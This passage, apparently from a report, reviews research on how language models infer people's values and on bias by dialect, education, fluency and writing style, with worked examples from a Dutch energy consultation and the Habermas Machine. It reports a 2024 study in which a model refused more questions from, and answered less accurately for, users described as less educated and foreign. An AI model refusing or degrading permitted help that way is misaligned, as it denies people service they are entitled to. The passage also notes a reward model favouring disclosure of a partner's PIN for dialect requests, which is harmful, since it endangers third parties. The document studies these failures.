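Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied something closer to value inference, although they compared people by race and gender. They used interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans each described the chapters of their lives in about 3,000 words. Three small open models summarised every interview and listed the person's core values. The researchers then added a sentence giving the person's race and gender, and checked whether the lists changed.

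The values the models listed changed with race and gender, even though the interviews were the same. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and another listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. This last change is the most credible because it appeared in every model. With 20 values, four groups and three models, a 5 percent significance threshold would produce a dozen or more shifts by chance. Subbiah and colleagues add that many of the shifts were small.

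Differences between groups aren't always errors. The models listed faith more often for Black participants, and 71 percent of them had described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26 percent of white participants.

Three psychology students who knew the interviews also rated summaries of eight of them. They rated one model's summaries as more faithful for white interviewees than for Black ones (3.33 to 2.92 on a four-point scale), another's as less faithful (2.54 to 2.88), and the third's as equally faithful. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees. One interviewee had described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarized this as a "hatred for white people". The interviewees had spoken at length, so short answers can't explain these errors.

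### One complaint in 36 styles

Texts by different people differ in content as well as style. To separate the two, researchers can use matched rewrites, which reword a text in another style while keeping its content. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) did this with 3,000 complaints from American consumers about financial companies. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, two levels of education, three levels of social status and three kinds of place. Priest told the models to preserve every fact.

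Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version: no action, a correction without payment, or money. The language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each return a single answer, while the third system, Jev, returns a probability for each option. Priest explored the first 2,000 complaints, wrote down the main hypotheses, and tested them once on the other 1,000.

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies, while urban and rural styles did equally well. On the held-out complaints, the largest average gap in how often a style received money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high-status and low-status styles. Few complaints received money at all, so this gap made complaints in low-status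 styles about 8 percent less likely to receive it than those in high-status styles.

Individual decisions varied much more. When the same complaint was written in two styles, GPT-4o-mini awarded money to one version and not the other 3.8 percent of the time. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5-mini and between 2.6 and 3.3 percent for Jev. For 23 percent of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money in some styles but not in others.

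These percentages look low partly because payments are rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6 percent of cases. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, it would have treated two versions of a complaint differently 15.7 percent of the time (2 × 0.086 × 0.914). Its actual rate was about a quarter of that.

The average gap can stay small because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 1,000 people each write a complaint in a college style and a high-school style, and style decides the outcome for 38 of them, who get money for only one version. If 21 of them get it for the college version and 17 for the high-school version, the average gap is only 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

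For value inference, the average gap matters most to a town that wants to know what its residents care about as a group, since errors that cancel out barely change the overall result. Inconsistency matters more to someone whose chatbot keeps a profile of her values. If she had worded one message differently, the profile might rank security above fairness, and she couldn't know. An audit that reported only the average gap would miss this inconsistency.

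The systems did respond to the facts in the complaints. When Priest changed those facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, the outcome moved 49 to 387 times as much as it did with the largest style gap. Facts altered during rewriting don't seem to explain the inconsistency. Two other language models checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. One found a material change in 3.3 percent of them and the other in 11.7 percent, though they rarely agreed on which ones. Without any of the rewrites that failed the check, 94 percent of GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency remained.

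How old, educated or well-off the writer sounded explained little of the variation. For Jev, effects of the intended style that appeared in both models' rewrites explained only about 1.6 percent of the variation between versions of a complaint. Which model did the rewriting explained nearly half, and the particular wording explained much of the rest.

The styles show how language models imitate a person with a high-school education, and real people may write quite differently. Choosing a remedy is also a different task from inferring values. A complaint usually contains dates, amounts and a request, which limit how far style can influence the decision. A five-word comment has none of these, so Priest's small average gaps are only weak evidence that style would have little effect in a consultation.

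### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Priest also tested removing differences in style before the system decides. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 18,000 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite and chronological style, then chose a remedy for each rewritten version. On the three-step scale of remedies, its education gap fell by 94 percent and its status gap by 87 percent. Its sensitivity to changes in the facts hardly fell.

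The benefit was smaller for payments. The education gap in how often styles received money fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the status gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42. When Priest repeated the comparison with new decisions on 100 complaints, the result was too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps. Older and college-educated styles had scored slightly better before, and afterwards they scored worse by nearly as much. A town that adopted this remedy because it worked with one system could introduce a new bias if it used a different system.

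Neither system's individual decisions became clearly more consistent. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is just another rewording, with its own arbitrary choices of wording. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, which could be due to chance.

Rewriting comments in a standard style is riskier for inferring values than for handling complaints. The standard style made complaints more formal and less emotional. What a bank owes a customer doesn't depend on how upset she sounds, but a resident's anger about a wind farm may be the best evidence of what she cares about. A town that tries standardising should also infer values from the original comments and treat any difference between the two results as a sign of uncertainty.

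### Second-language English

Priest's styles didn't include second-language English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied it in *Lost in Translation* by measuring how a request's fluency affects a chatbot's answer. They had a language model translate requests for writing help, which people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, into English at several levels of skill. Each translation had a target level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions. The researchers gave the same 5,000 versions to each of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

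Each additional point on one of these fluency measures was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality, so going from the bottom level to the top on a single measure would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. A tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points. A hesitant writer using a large model might therefore get answers no better than those a fluent writer gets from a much smaller one.

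The models didn't carry spelling and grammar errors over into their answers. But when a request had thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness. Correcting spelling wouldn't fix a disorganised request, but it should still help, because content and mechanics had the strongest links to the overall quality of the answer.

In value inference, this is most worrying when a chatbot writes on someone's behalf, for example when it turns a conversation into a card describing one of her values. If she explains herself in a jumbled way, the card may be vague even though its spelling is perfect. An analyst who sees only the card would probably assume she had little to say.

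FABLE's English is machine-written too, and all of it is translated from Chinese. Human checkers rated 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so lost meaning may explain some of the drop in answer quality. The answer ratings are also approximate, because the rating model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the very short requests, which makes the results less relevant to people who write only a few words.

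Some evidence comes from real second-language writers, but it concerns programs that try to detect AI-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students. One detector wrongly flagged nearly 98 percent of the essays as AI-written, while the detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers' texts. *Style as a Confound* (2026) attributes such errors to simpler sentences, more repetition and a smaller range of words, which are also common in AI-written text. It cautions that subject matter and personal habits may also contribute.

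Detecting AI text is a very different task from inferring values, but it could still affect a consultation. A town that used a detector to throw out AI-written comments might also discard many that residents wrote themselves in a second language.

### Education and what a model knows about the writer

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that some language models gave worse answers when a user appeared to have little education. The researchers placed short self-descriptions before multiple-choice questions. One was by a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, and another was by Alexei, who came from a Russian village, had little schooling and wrote imperfect English.

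In one comparison on science questions, Claude Opus, then one of the leading models, answered 95.6 percent correctly when users didn't describe themselves, 91.7 percent when they described themselves as Americans with little education, and 69.3 percent when they described themselves as Iranians with little education. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when users didn't describe themselves. It imitated the user's English in some replies, and in one it told a user that a question about the ovulation cycle didn't match his interest in fishing and old cars.

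Much stronger models have since replaced these, and the self-descriptions were caricatures that stated each user's background outright. Analysts of a consultation can keep such details from the model, which would prevent both that problem and the shifts that Subbiah and colleagues found. The writer's style is harder to remove, and a model might guess her background from it.

Newer models don't seem to be good at guessing writers' characteristics from their posts alone. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a test of this. For most characteristics, the models did little or no better than always naming the most common group. Claude identified race correctly 79 percent of the time, the same accuracy as answering "White" for everyone.

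Style can affect a model's decision even when the model doesn't identify the writer's group. When asked about the writers' education, GPT-4o-mini labelled 92 percent of Priest's rewrites as the work of college-educated people, although half were in a high-school style. Its decisions still differed between the two styles, so asking a model to guess who wrote a comment is a poor test of whether it treats groups equally.

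### African American English

The best-known evidence on dialect prejudice in language models also dates from 2024. Priest reports that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts that differed in dialect, and the models judged people who used African American English more harshly. This prejudice didn't show when the prompt mentioned race openly, so a developer who tested only for reactions to racial labels would have missed it.

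Newer models still make more mistakes in African American English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on matched questions in mathematics, logic, planning and programming. When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, it got 91.1 percent right in standard American English and 88.0 percent in African American English, so its error rate was about a third higher in the dialect. Without step-by-step reasoning, the gap grew from 3.1 to 3.7 points. All eight models did worse overall in the dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 points.

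Yang also found that African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. A tool that handles misspellings well may therefore still do badly with a dialect. Checking that two versions mean the same isn't enough to rule out a drop in accuracy, because a program that compares meanings had rated matched texts in the two dialects as very similar.

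Bias can also enter through reward models, which developers use during training to score a language model's answers instead of asking people which they prefer. Value inference uses a similar model, called a preference predictor, to predict from a person's text how she would rank proposals. If the predictor handled her dialect badly, it could misjudge her ranking even if nobody had mislabelled her values.

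Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the requests and answers into African American English. On the converted text, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's phone PIN was in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the request was in African American English.

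All 17 models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals. But this preference largely disappeared when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models then favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. The models may have scored the converted answers lower partly because they sounded unnatural, since reviewers rated one part of the conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Yang's test of ten reward models also found small preferences, and their direction depended on the kind of question.

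The contrast between converted and human-written text is a reason for caution about every result here that depends on machine-written styles, including Priest's and FABLE's. A gap may reflect how a system reacts to an imitation of a group's writing. The group's own writing could produce a smaller gap, a larger one, or one in the opposite direction.

### The gaps compared

The tasks closest to value inference come first in this table. The gaps are in different units, so they can't be ranked by size.

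| Study | Task | Groups compared | Size of gap | Distance from value inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Listing core values from life stories | Race and gender | Many small shifts; self-awareness or personal growth listed less often for Black men by all three models | Very close task, but no test of education, first language or dialect |
| Dubreuil and colleagues | Detecting stance in posts | Dialect; simple and complex writing | Average gap in true positive rate of 0.04 to 0.09 for dialect and 0.07 to 0.20 for complexity | Close; older models and few texts |
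| Mire and colleagues | Predicting which answer is better | African American and standard English | 4 points less accurate on average | Moderate; relevant to preference predictors |
| Priest | Choosing remedies for complaints | Machine-written styles by age, education, status and place | Average gaps within 0.5 points; 2.6 to 6.3% of paired decisions differ | Moderate; similar reading of free text, different decision |
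| Zhou and colleagues | Answering requests for writing help | Levels of English fluency | 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5 per fluency point | Far; relevant when a chatbot writes for someone |
| Yang | Answering reasoning questions | African American and standard English | 3 to 4 points less accurate for GPT-5.5 | Far; measures comprehension and reasoning |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Answering multiple-choice questions | Stated education, English proficiency and country | Up to 26 points less accurate for one 2024 model | Far; the model was told who was asking |
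| *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* | Detecting AI-written text | Chinese students and native English speakers | Nearly 98% of students' essays wrongly flagged by one detector; few errors for native speakers | Very far; relevant to screening comments |

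## Ranking one person's values from choices and reasons

Once each reason has its value labels, an analyst can try to rank one resident's values. Liscio and colleagues compared five methods for this on the Dutch energy survey. The methods are simple enough to work through by hand, even for a resident who wrote nothing.

The municipality ran the survey in April and May 2020, after developing the six policies with 45 citizens. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 reasons. The other 500 participants, 36 percent of the total, gave none. On average, participants gave 29 of their 100 points to the policy in which the municipality takes the lead, 22 to the one in which inhabitants do it themselves, and 15 or fewer to each of the others.

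Dividing points can be hard too. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022), which describes the whole consultation, quotes a participant who thought that distributing points was "a bit difficult for many people". Another participant expected many residents to drop out because the questions were too complicated. Among those who finished, education made little difference to how they divided their points. Each additional level of education was associated with about 1.2 more points for leaving energy to the market and no clear change for any other policy.

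### The table that turns points into values

Points show which policies a resident likes, so the analyst needs to link policies to values. Liscio and colleagues used a table with a 1 wherever a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 everywhere else. They counted a value as relevant if annotators had found it in at least 20 of the reasons residents wrote for that policy.

| | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Inhabitants do it | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Supply the country |
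|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A value's score is the total number of points the resident gave to policies with a 1 in that value's row:

U(v) = Σ VO(v, o) × c(o), summed over the six policies

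Here c(o) is the number of points she gave to policy o, and VO(v, o) is the table's entry for value v and policy o. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives her ranking.

For six of the ten possible pairs of values, the table sets an order that no division of points could reverse. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every policy, so it scores 100 for every participant and always comes first or ties for first, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. Self-determination can never rank above nature, because every policy that counts towards self-determination also counts towards nature. Leadership can never rank above cooperation for the same reason.

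The first two columns contain only 1s, so a point for either of those policies raises all five scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Yet these policies received about half of all points. If a resident splits her points 70 to 30 between inhabitants doing it themselves and municipal leadership, and writes nothing, all five of her values tie at 100.

### Five methods

- Choices only. The analyst applies the formula and ignores anything the resident wrote.
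- Reasons only. Each value gets one point for every reason that mentions it.
- Reasons as tie-breakers. The analyst starts from the ranking based on choices. When two values tie, one that the resident mentioned goes above one that she didn't.
- Reasons over choices. The analyst again starts from the ranking based on choices. If the resident's reason for a policy mentions a value, the analyst looks for unmentioned values that rank higher, changes their entries for that policy from 1 to 0, and recalculates the scores.
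- Reasons compared across policies. Suppose a resident explains policy 1 with leadership and policy 2 with self-determination, and the table has a 1 for both values under both policies. The analyst changes the entries for self-determination under policy 1 and leadership under policy 2 to 0.

Liscio and colleagues also ran the last three methods in sequence, comparing across policies first and breaking ties last. This combination performed best in their evaluation.

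The two methods that edit the table only remove 1s, which can have strange effects. Suppose a resident gives all her points to storage and gives cooperation as her reason, but the table has a 0 for cooperation under storage. The method that puts reasons over choices removes the three 1s in the storage column, so all five of her values score zero. In the combined method, the tie-breaking step then puts cooperation first.

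Comparing reasons across policies can also lower a value's score because the resident mentioned it. Suppose a resident gave 10 points to policy 1, citing leadership, and 20 to policy 2, citing self-determination. Leadership would lose 20 points and self-determination 10, while cost-effectiveness, which the resident never mentioned, would keep its 100. This may be why the method did slightly worse in the evaluation than using choices alone.

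### Two residents with the same points

Suppose Anke and Jitske both divide their points as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, the division in Liscio and colleagues' worked example. Both women get the same scores from their choices alone: 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

Anke writes reasons for policies 3 and 6, and both of them mention only cooperation. Jitske writes nothing.

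| Method | Anke's ranking | Jitske's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination | The same |
| Reasons only | Cooperation, then a four-way tie | A five-way tie |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | As from choices only | As from choices only |
| Reasons over choices | Cooperation, nature, leadership, cost-effectiveness, self-determination | As from choices only |
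| Reasons compared across policies | As from choices only | As from choices only |
| Combined | As with reasons over choices | As from choices only |

When reasons take priority over choices, Anke's cost-effectiveness score loses the 30 points she gave to policy 3 and the 20 she gave to policy 6. The score falls to 50, which moves cost-effectiveness from first place to fourth. The new order seems reasonable for cooperation and cost-effectiveness, since she twice gave cooperation as her reason and never mentioned cost-effectiveness.

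The rest of her new ranking is harder to defend. Nature and leadership are now above cost-effectiveness, although Anke mentioned none of the three. The method removes 1s only for values that ranked above the one she mentioned. Nature started below cooperation, so it kept its 20 points from policy 6, while cost-effectiveness lost the same 20 points.

Jitske may value cooperation as much as Anke does, but in her ranking cost-effectiveness stays first.

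### Where Jitske's ranking comes from

Siebert, Liscio and colleagues first set out these methods in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), where they called the table an "initial guess" at people's value preferences. Anke's reasons correct that guess, but Jitske has given nothing that could correct it, so her ranking depends on what other people wrote about the policies she chose.

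It also depends on the analyst's cut-off of 20 reasons. Annotators found cooperation in 35 of the reasons for policy 3 and 31 of those for policy 6, so raising the cut-off to 40 would change both entries to 0. A single cut-off makes it easier for values to qualify under popular policies. Annotators made 604 marks for the five values in the reasons for policy 1, compared with 155 for policy 6, which helps explain why the first two columns contain only 1s.

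An analyst could avoid a cut-off by using shares. For example, self-determination received 52 percent of the marks for policy 2, so it would get 52 percent of a resident's points for that policy. The three versions of the table give these scores for Jitske:

| Value | Cut-off of 20 | Cut-off of 40 | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 (1st) | 100 (1st) | 31.7 (1st) |
| Cooperation | 80 (2nd) | 30 (4th) | 16.0 (3rd) |
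| Nature and landscape | 70 (3rd) | 50 (3rd) | 23.3 (2nd) |
| Leadership | 60 (4th) | 60 (2nd) | 14.6 (4th) |
| Self-determination | 30 (5th) | 20 (5th) | 14.5 (5th) |

Cooperation is second, fourth or third, although Jitske's points are the same each time.

Shares make better use of the points than a cut-off does. The resident with the five-way tie would get 38 for self-determination, 22 for leadership, 20 for cooperation, 15 for cost-effectiveness and 6 for nature, which is a believable guess about someone who wants inhabitants to run their own energy. But using shares still means assuming that supporters who wrote nothing have the same values as those who wrote.

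That assumption could easily be wrong. Residents read in the full description of policy 1 that the municipality could help "inhabitants who have little to spend". Some people may have chosen the policy for that reason, and people with little money may also be less used to writing comments. Equality received only 113 marks, so it isn't among the five values that Liscio and colleagues kept and couldn't appear in anyone's ranking, no matter how the points were divided.

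Liscio and colleagues suggest other starting points for the table, including an earlier consultation, policy-makers' estimates, estimates for each demographic group, or participants' own reports of their values. Of these, only participants' own reports would add anything Jitske herself said.

### What the evaluation measured

Two evaluators who knew the survey looked at participants' points and reasons without seeing the methods' rankings. For each pair of values, they judged whether the participant ranked the first higher, the second higher or both equally, and they could also answer "I do not know". They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" 281 times.

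Both evaluators gave a judgement on 269 of the comparisons, and they agreed on 122 of those, or 45 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.247. Where they agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combined method.

This is good evidence that written reasons change what a careful reader concludes about a person. But the figure of 2.64 overstates the typical difference, because Liscio and colleagues chose pairs from rankings on which the methods diverged. It is also based on cases that two informed readers found clear enough to agree on, fewer than half of those they both judged.

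The evaluation can't show whether the combined method is accurate for people who gave no reasons. The evaluators read the same reasons that the method used, so a method that follows those reasons will tend to agree with the evaluators. If they had looked at Jitske's answers, they would have seen only her points and had to guess too. For her, the combined method also gives the same ranking as choices alone, which was one of the two least successful methods even among people who wrote reasons. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outside evaluators limits their results and that asking the participants would be better, but they don't raise the problem of participants who gave no reasons.

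The method also affects how values rank across the whole group. On average, leadership tied for last when Liscio and colleagues used choices alone and ranked first when they used reasons alone. A municipality trying to find out whether its residents want it to take charge would get opposite answers from the two methods.

### Choosing whom to ask again

Liscio and colleagues also designed a strategy for going back to the participants whose ranking from choices differs most from their ranking from reasons, on the theory that the biggest conflicts reveal the biggest mistakes. They measured the difference with the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings one pair of values at a time. A pair adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 0 if they agree. With five values, the distance runs from 0 to 20.

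Anke's distance is 8. Her choices rank cost-effectiveness above cooperation and her reasons rank it below, which adds 2. The six pairs among the values she didn't mention add 1 each. Jitske's distance is 10, because her reasons tie all five values and her choices put every pair in order, so each of the ten pairs adds 1. She scores higher than Anke even though only Anke contradicted herself. The strategy therefore tended to pick people who had written little, as Liscio and colleagues noticed.

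They tested the strategy in a simulation. A classifier learned to label reasons from a small sample, the strategy chose 39 people, and the classifier then also trained on the human labels for those people's reasons. After five rounds, the strategy had done no better than choosing people at random at improving the classifier or bringing everyone's rankings closer to those from a fully trained classifier. All three approaches they compared came close to the fully trained classifier's performance with about 30 percent of the reasons.

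Nobody asked residents follow-up questions in this test, so the result provides little evidence about whether such questions help the people who answer them. The pool also can't have included the 500 participants who wrote nothing, because 39 people is 5 percent of nine-tenths of the 876 who wrote.

A town could improve the strategy by counting reversals and ties separately. Anke has a reversal, so someone should ask her whether cooperation really matters more to her than cost. Jitske has only ties, so it would be pointless to ask her whether the program labelled her reasons correctly, which is the question Liscio and colleagues had in mind. But she could answer a yes-or-no question like the one in Siebert and colleagues' paper, where an AI agent asks a user to confirm that privacy matters more to her than social recognition.

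### Inferring values from ratings

Some newer methods don't require the person to write anything. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a person's past ratings, such as answers to opinion polls or judgements of whether a chatbot conversation was toxic. The model wrote a value profile, a short list of values that might explain those ratings. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

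They measured how much the profile improved these predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person, and how much the ratings themselves did. On the four large datasets, profiles written by the best model kept more than 70 percent of the improvement. The results for American opinion questions give an idea of the size of the effect:

| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
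|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% |
| One earlier answer | 53.9% |
| Four earlier answers | 58.0% |
| Eight earlier answers | 60.0% |
| Value profile | 60.3% |
| Demographic details, including party and ideology | 61.0% |
| Up to 32 earlier answers | 62.3% |

A profile was about as useful for prediction as eight answers. Demographic details did slightly better on these questions because political affiliation predicts political opinions, but they added very little on the other large datasets that included them. The quality of the model that writes the profile also matters. On toxicity judgements, profiles written by two smaller models made predictions slightly worse than they were with no information about the person.

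For someone like Jitske, this is an attractive alternative to a table built from other people's reasons. But predicting what a person will choose is easier than knowing why. If a resident opposes every subsidy, a profile that lists thrift and one that lists distrust of the municipality could predict her answers equally well. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values may fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They also tell the model in the prompt that it may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive.

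They also expect profiles to work less well for values that ordinary language doesn't commonly capture, which would include many tacit values. They leave it to future work to study whom profiles represent badly. The method removes the need to write, but it may still favour people whose values are easy to put into words, because the model has to put those values into words for them.

The Dutch survey also collected only six numbers per person, and research on taste suggests that this is too few. *Undertone* (2026) predicts how individuals will rate images, starting from what people in general like. On one dataset, its predictions had an average rank correlation with a person's actual ratings of 0.640 without any ratings from that person, 0.648 with ten and 0.676 with a hundred. One to five ratings made almost no difference. On another dataset, where individual tastes differed more from general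 taste, the correlation started at 0.421, and ten ratings added 0.111. A default based on general taste can therefore look accurate on average while predicting poorly for people with unusual tastes.

Even many ratings may not be enough to rank one person's values reliably. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) estimated personal weights from people's ratings of jokes, with a median of 70 jokes each. Comparing two halves of each person's ratings gave a reliability of only 0.26 for these estimates, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. Values may be more stable than a sense of humour, but a town can run the same check on its residents' answers. If security comes first in the ranking from one half of a resident's answers and last in the ranking from the other, her ranking isn't yet reliable enough to report.

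### Predicting from past annotations

Past annotations are another possible source of evidence. Dobrinoiu and colleagues used them to predict how individual annotators would read the Dutch comments, so inferring the annotators' own priorities would take a further step. Annotators don't have to write anything, but they do have to read comments closely and classify them, which would be too hard for many of the people who leave comment boxes empty.

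The predictions also worked better for some people than others. The best F1 score was 0.30 for one annotator and 0.44 for another, who knew the most about value theory. All five annotators were computer science students, so a sample of residents would probably vary more. Dobrinoiu and colleagues warn that such systems could better serve people with more "learnable" patterns and create a new kind of digital inequality.

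### Asking people to rate their values

The simplest method that needs no writing is to ask people about their values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* takes its profiles from 959 Americans who answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the score for each value is the average of its items compared with the respondent's average across all values.

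A 57-item questionnaire is long for someone who reads slowly, and Liscio and colleagues cite criticism that such questionnaires are incomplete and ignore context. A town could instead ask five or six questions aloud about the values at stake in its energy plans, and it should include an option for values that aren't on the list.

Evidence from film ratings suggests that asking people is most useful when other data are scarce. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's guesses about how they would rate a film with the predictions of recommender systems. Among the third of films with the fewest earlier ratings, people's guesses had a correlation of 0.65 with the ratings they later gave. The correlation was 0.41 for a standard recommender method and 0.13 for the film site's own predictions. This may also apply to silent participants, since a town has the least other data about them,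 although knowing which films you'll enjoy isn't the same as knowing whether you put fairness above thrift.

### Reporting ties and unknowns

The evaluators of the Dutch rankings had four possible answers for each pair of values, including "I do not know". The methods they were judging can give only the other three. The evaluators answered "I do not know" in more than a quarter of their comparisons, even though they could read the participants' reasons. A method that always produces a complete ranking does not show at least that much doubt, and probably more for people who wrote nothing.

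A better record would treat each pair of values separately and state what the order is based on. "Equal" should mean that the person gave some sign of caring equally about both, for example by saying so. Any other pair that the evidence can't order should be marked "unknown".

Two checks help to find the unknowns. One is to ask whether a different division of points could have reversed the order. With Liscio and colleagues' original table, nothing Jitske chose could have put cooperation above cost-effectiveness, so that order isn't evidence about her. The other is to see whether the order survives a reasonable change to the table. Applied to four of the ten pairs, the checks give this record:

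| Pair | Anke | Jitske |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and cost-effectiveness | Cooperation higher, from her own reasons | Cost-effectiveness perhaps higher, from her points and other people's reasons |
| Cooperation and nature | Cooperation higher, from her own reasons | Unknown, because the order depends on the table |
| Nature and leadership | Unknown, because the order depends on the table | Unknown, because the order depends on the table |
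| Nature and self-determination | Nature perhaps higher, from her points and other people's reasons | Nature perhaps higher, from her points and other people's reasons |

Jitske's points can't show whether cooperation or nature matters more to her, but she could say which if there is time for one more question.

A system that gives probabilities can replace "perhaps" with a number, such as a 60 percent chance that Jitske puts nature above self-determination. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60 percent of the statements given that probability turn out to be true. Sorensen and colleagues found that their predictions of ratings were well calibrated, but checking calibration for values requires asking some people, including silent participants, what they value.

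The unknowns also need to stay in the dataset when other people reuse it. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, which reused the combined method's rankings, describes the 876 people in that dataset as the set of all participants, so the silent participants are no longer counted. If the dataset had kept a row for each of them, with their points and mostly unknown pairs, later researchers could at least have seen that they took part.

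## Combining many people's texts into one summary or statement

A town that has ranked the values of each of its 1,376 residents still needs a single result to act on. Some systems skip the rankings and turn many people's comments directly into one text. This saves time, but the views of people who write little can be left out without anyone noticing.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's experimental mediator, is one of the most thoroughly tested of these systems. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried it with more than 5,700 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

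1. Opinions. Each person has five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words in private. The average is 65.
2. Candidates. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Predicted rankings. A preference predictor reads one person's opinion and estimates how much that person would agree with each candidate. It does this for everyone, which gives each person a predicted ranking.
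4. Simulated election. The machine combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. A candidate that would beat every other candidate head to head wins, and near-identical candidates don't split the vote.
5. Real vote. The participants see the winners of four such runs and rank them. The same voting rule picks one.
6. Critiques. Each person writes a short criticism of that statement, again in private.
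7. Revision. The machine writes new candidates that take the critiques into account and repeats the simulated election. Participants rank the results, then choose between the best revised statement and the best original one.

The votes in step 4 are predicted, and participants cast their own in step 5. If the predictions are wrong for someone, she can still rank a bad statement last, but she can choose only among the four statements she is shown.

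Those four also depend on which candidates the language model wrote. Its developers ruled out exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates diverse. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on 42.3 million comments on American regulations, language models were asked how a proposed rule should change. They mostly made the points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt gave them a persona. These models were writing comments from scratch, not summarising, but a model that has only five words from a resident may also have to add points that the resident didn't make.

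### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group wrote a statement for the rest. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

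Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. Their views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

To measure how much influence minorities had, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. They then calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would put each group statement at its position on the line. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

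This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply favor the majority, but the test relies on opinions as people wrote them. A text's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with how strongly its writer said she agreed, so many texts were some way from their writer's real view. If someone firmly opposes a proposal but writes vaguely, her text will land near the middle, and a statement near the middle will seem to represent her well. The extra weight in the revised statements also came from written critiques, so it may have gone mainly to dissenters who could explain what was wrong.

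*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the result holds only on average. It argues for a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every deliberation, so they can avoid the statements they disagree with most.

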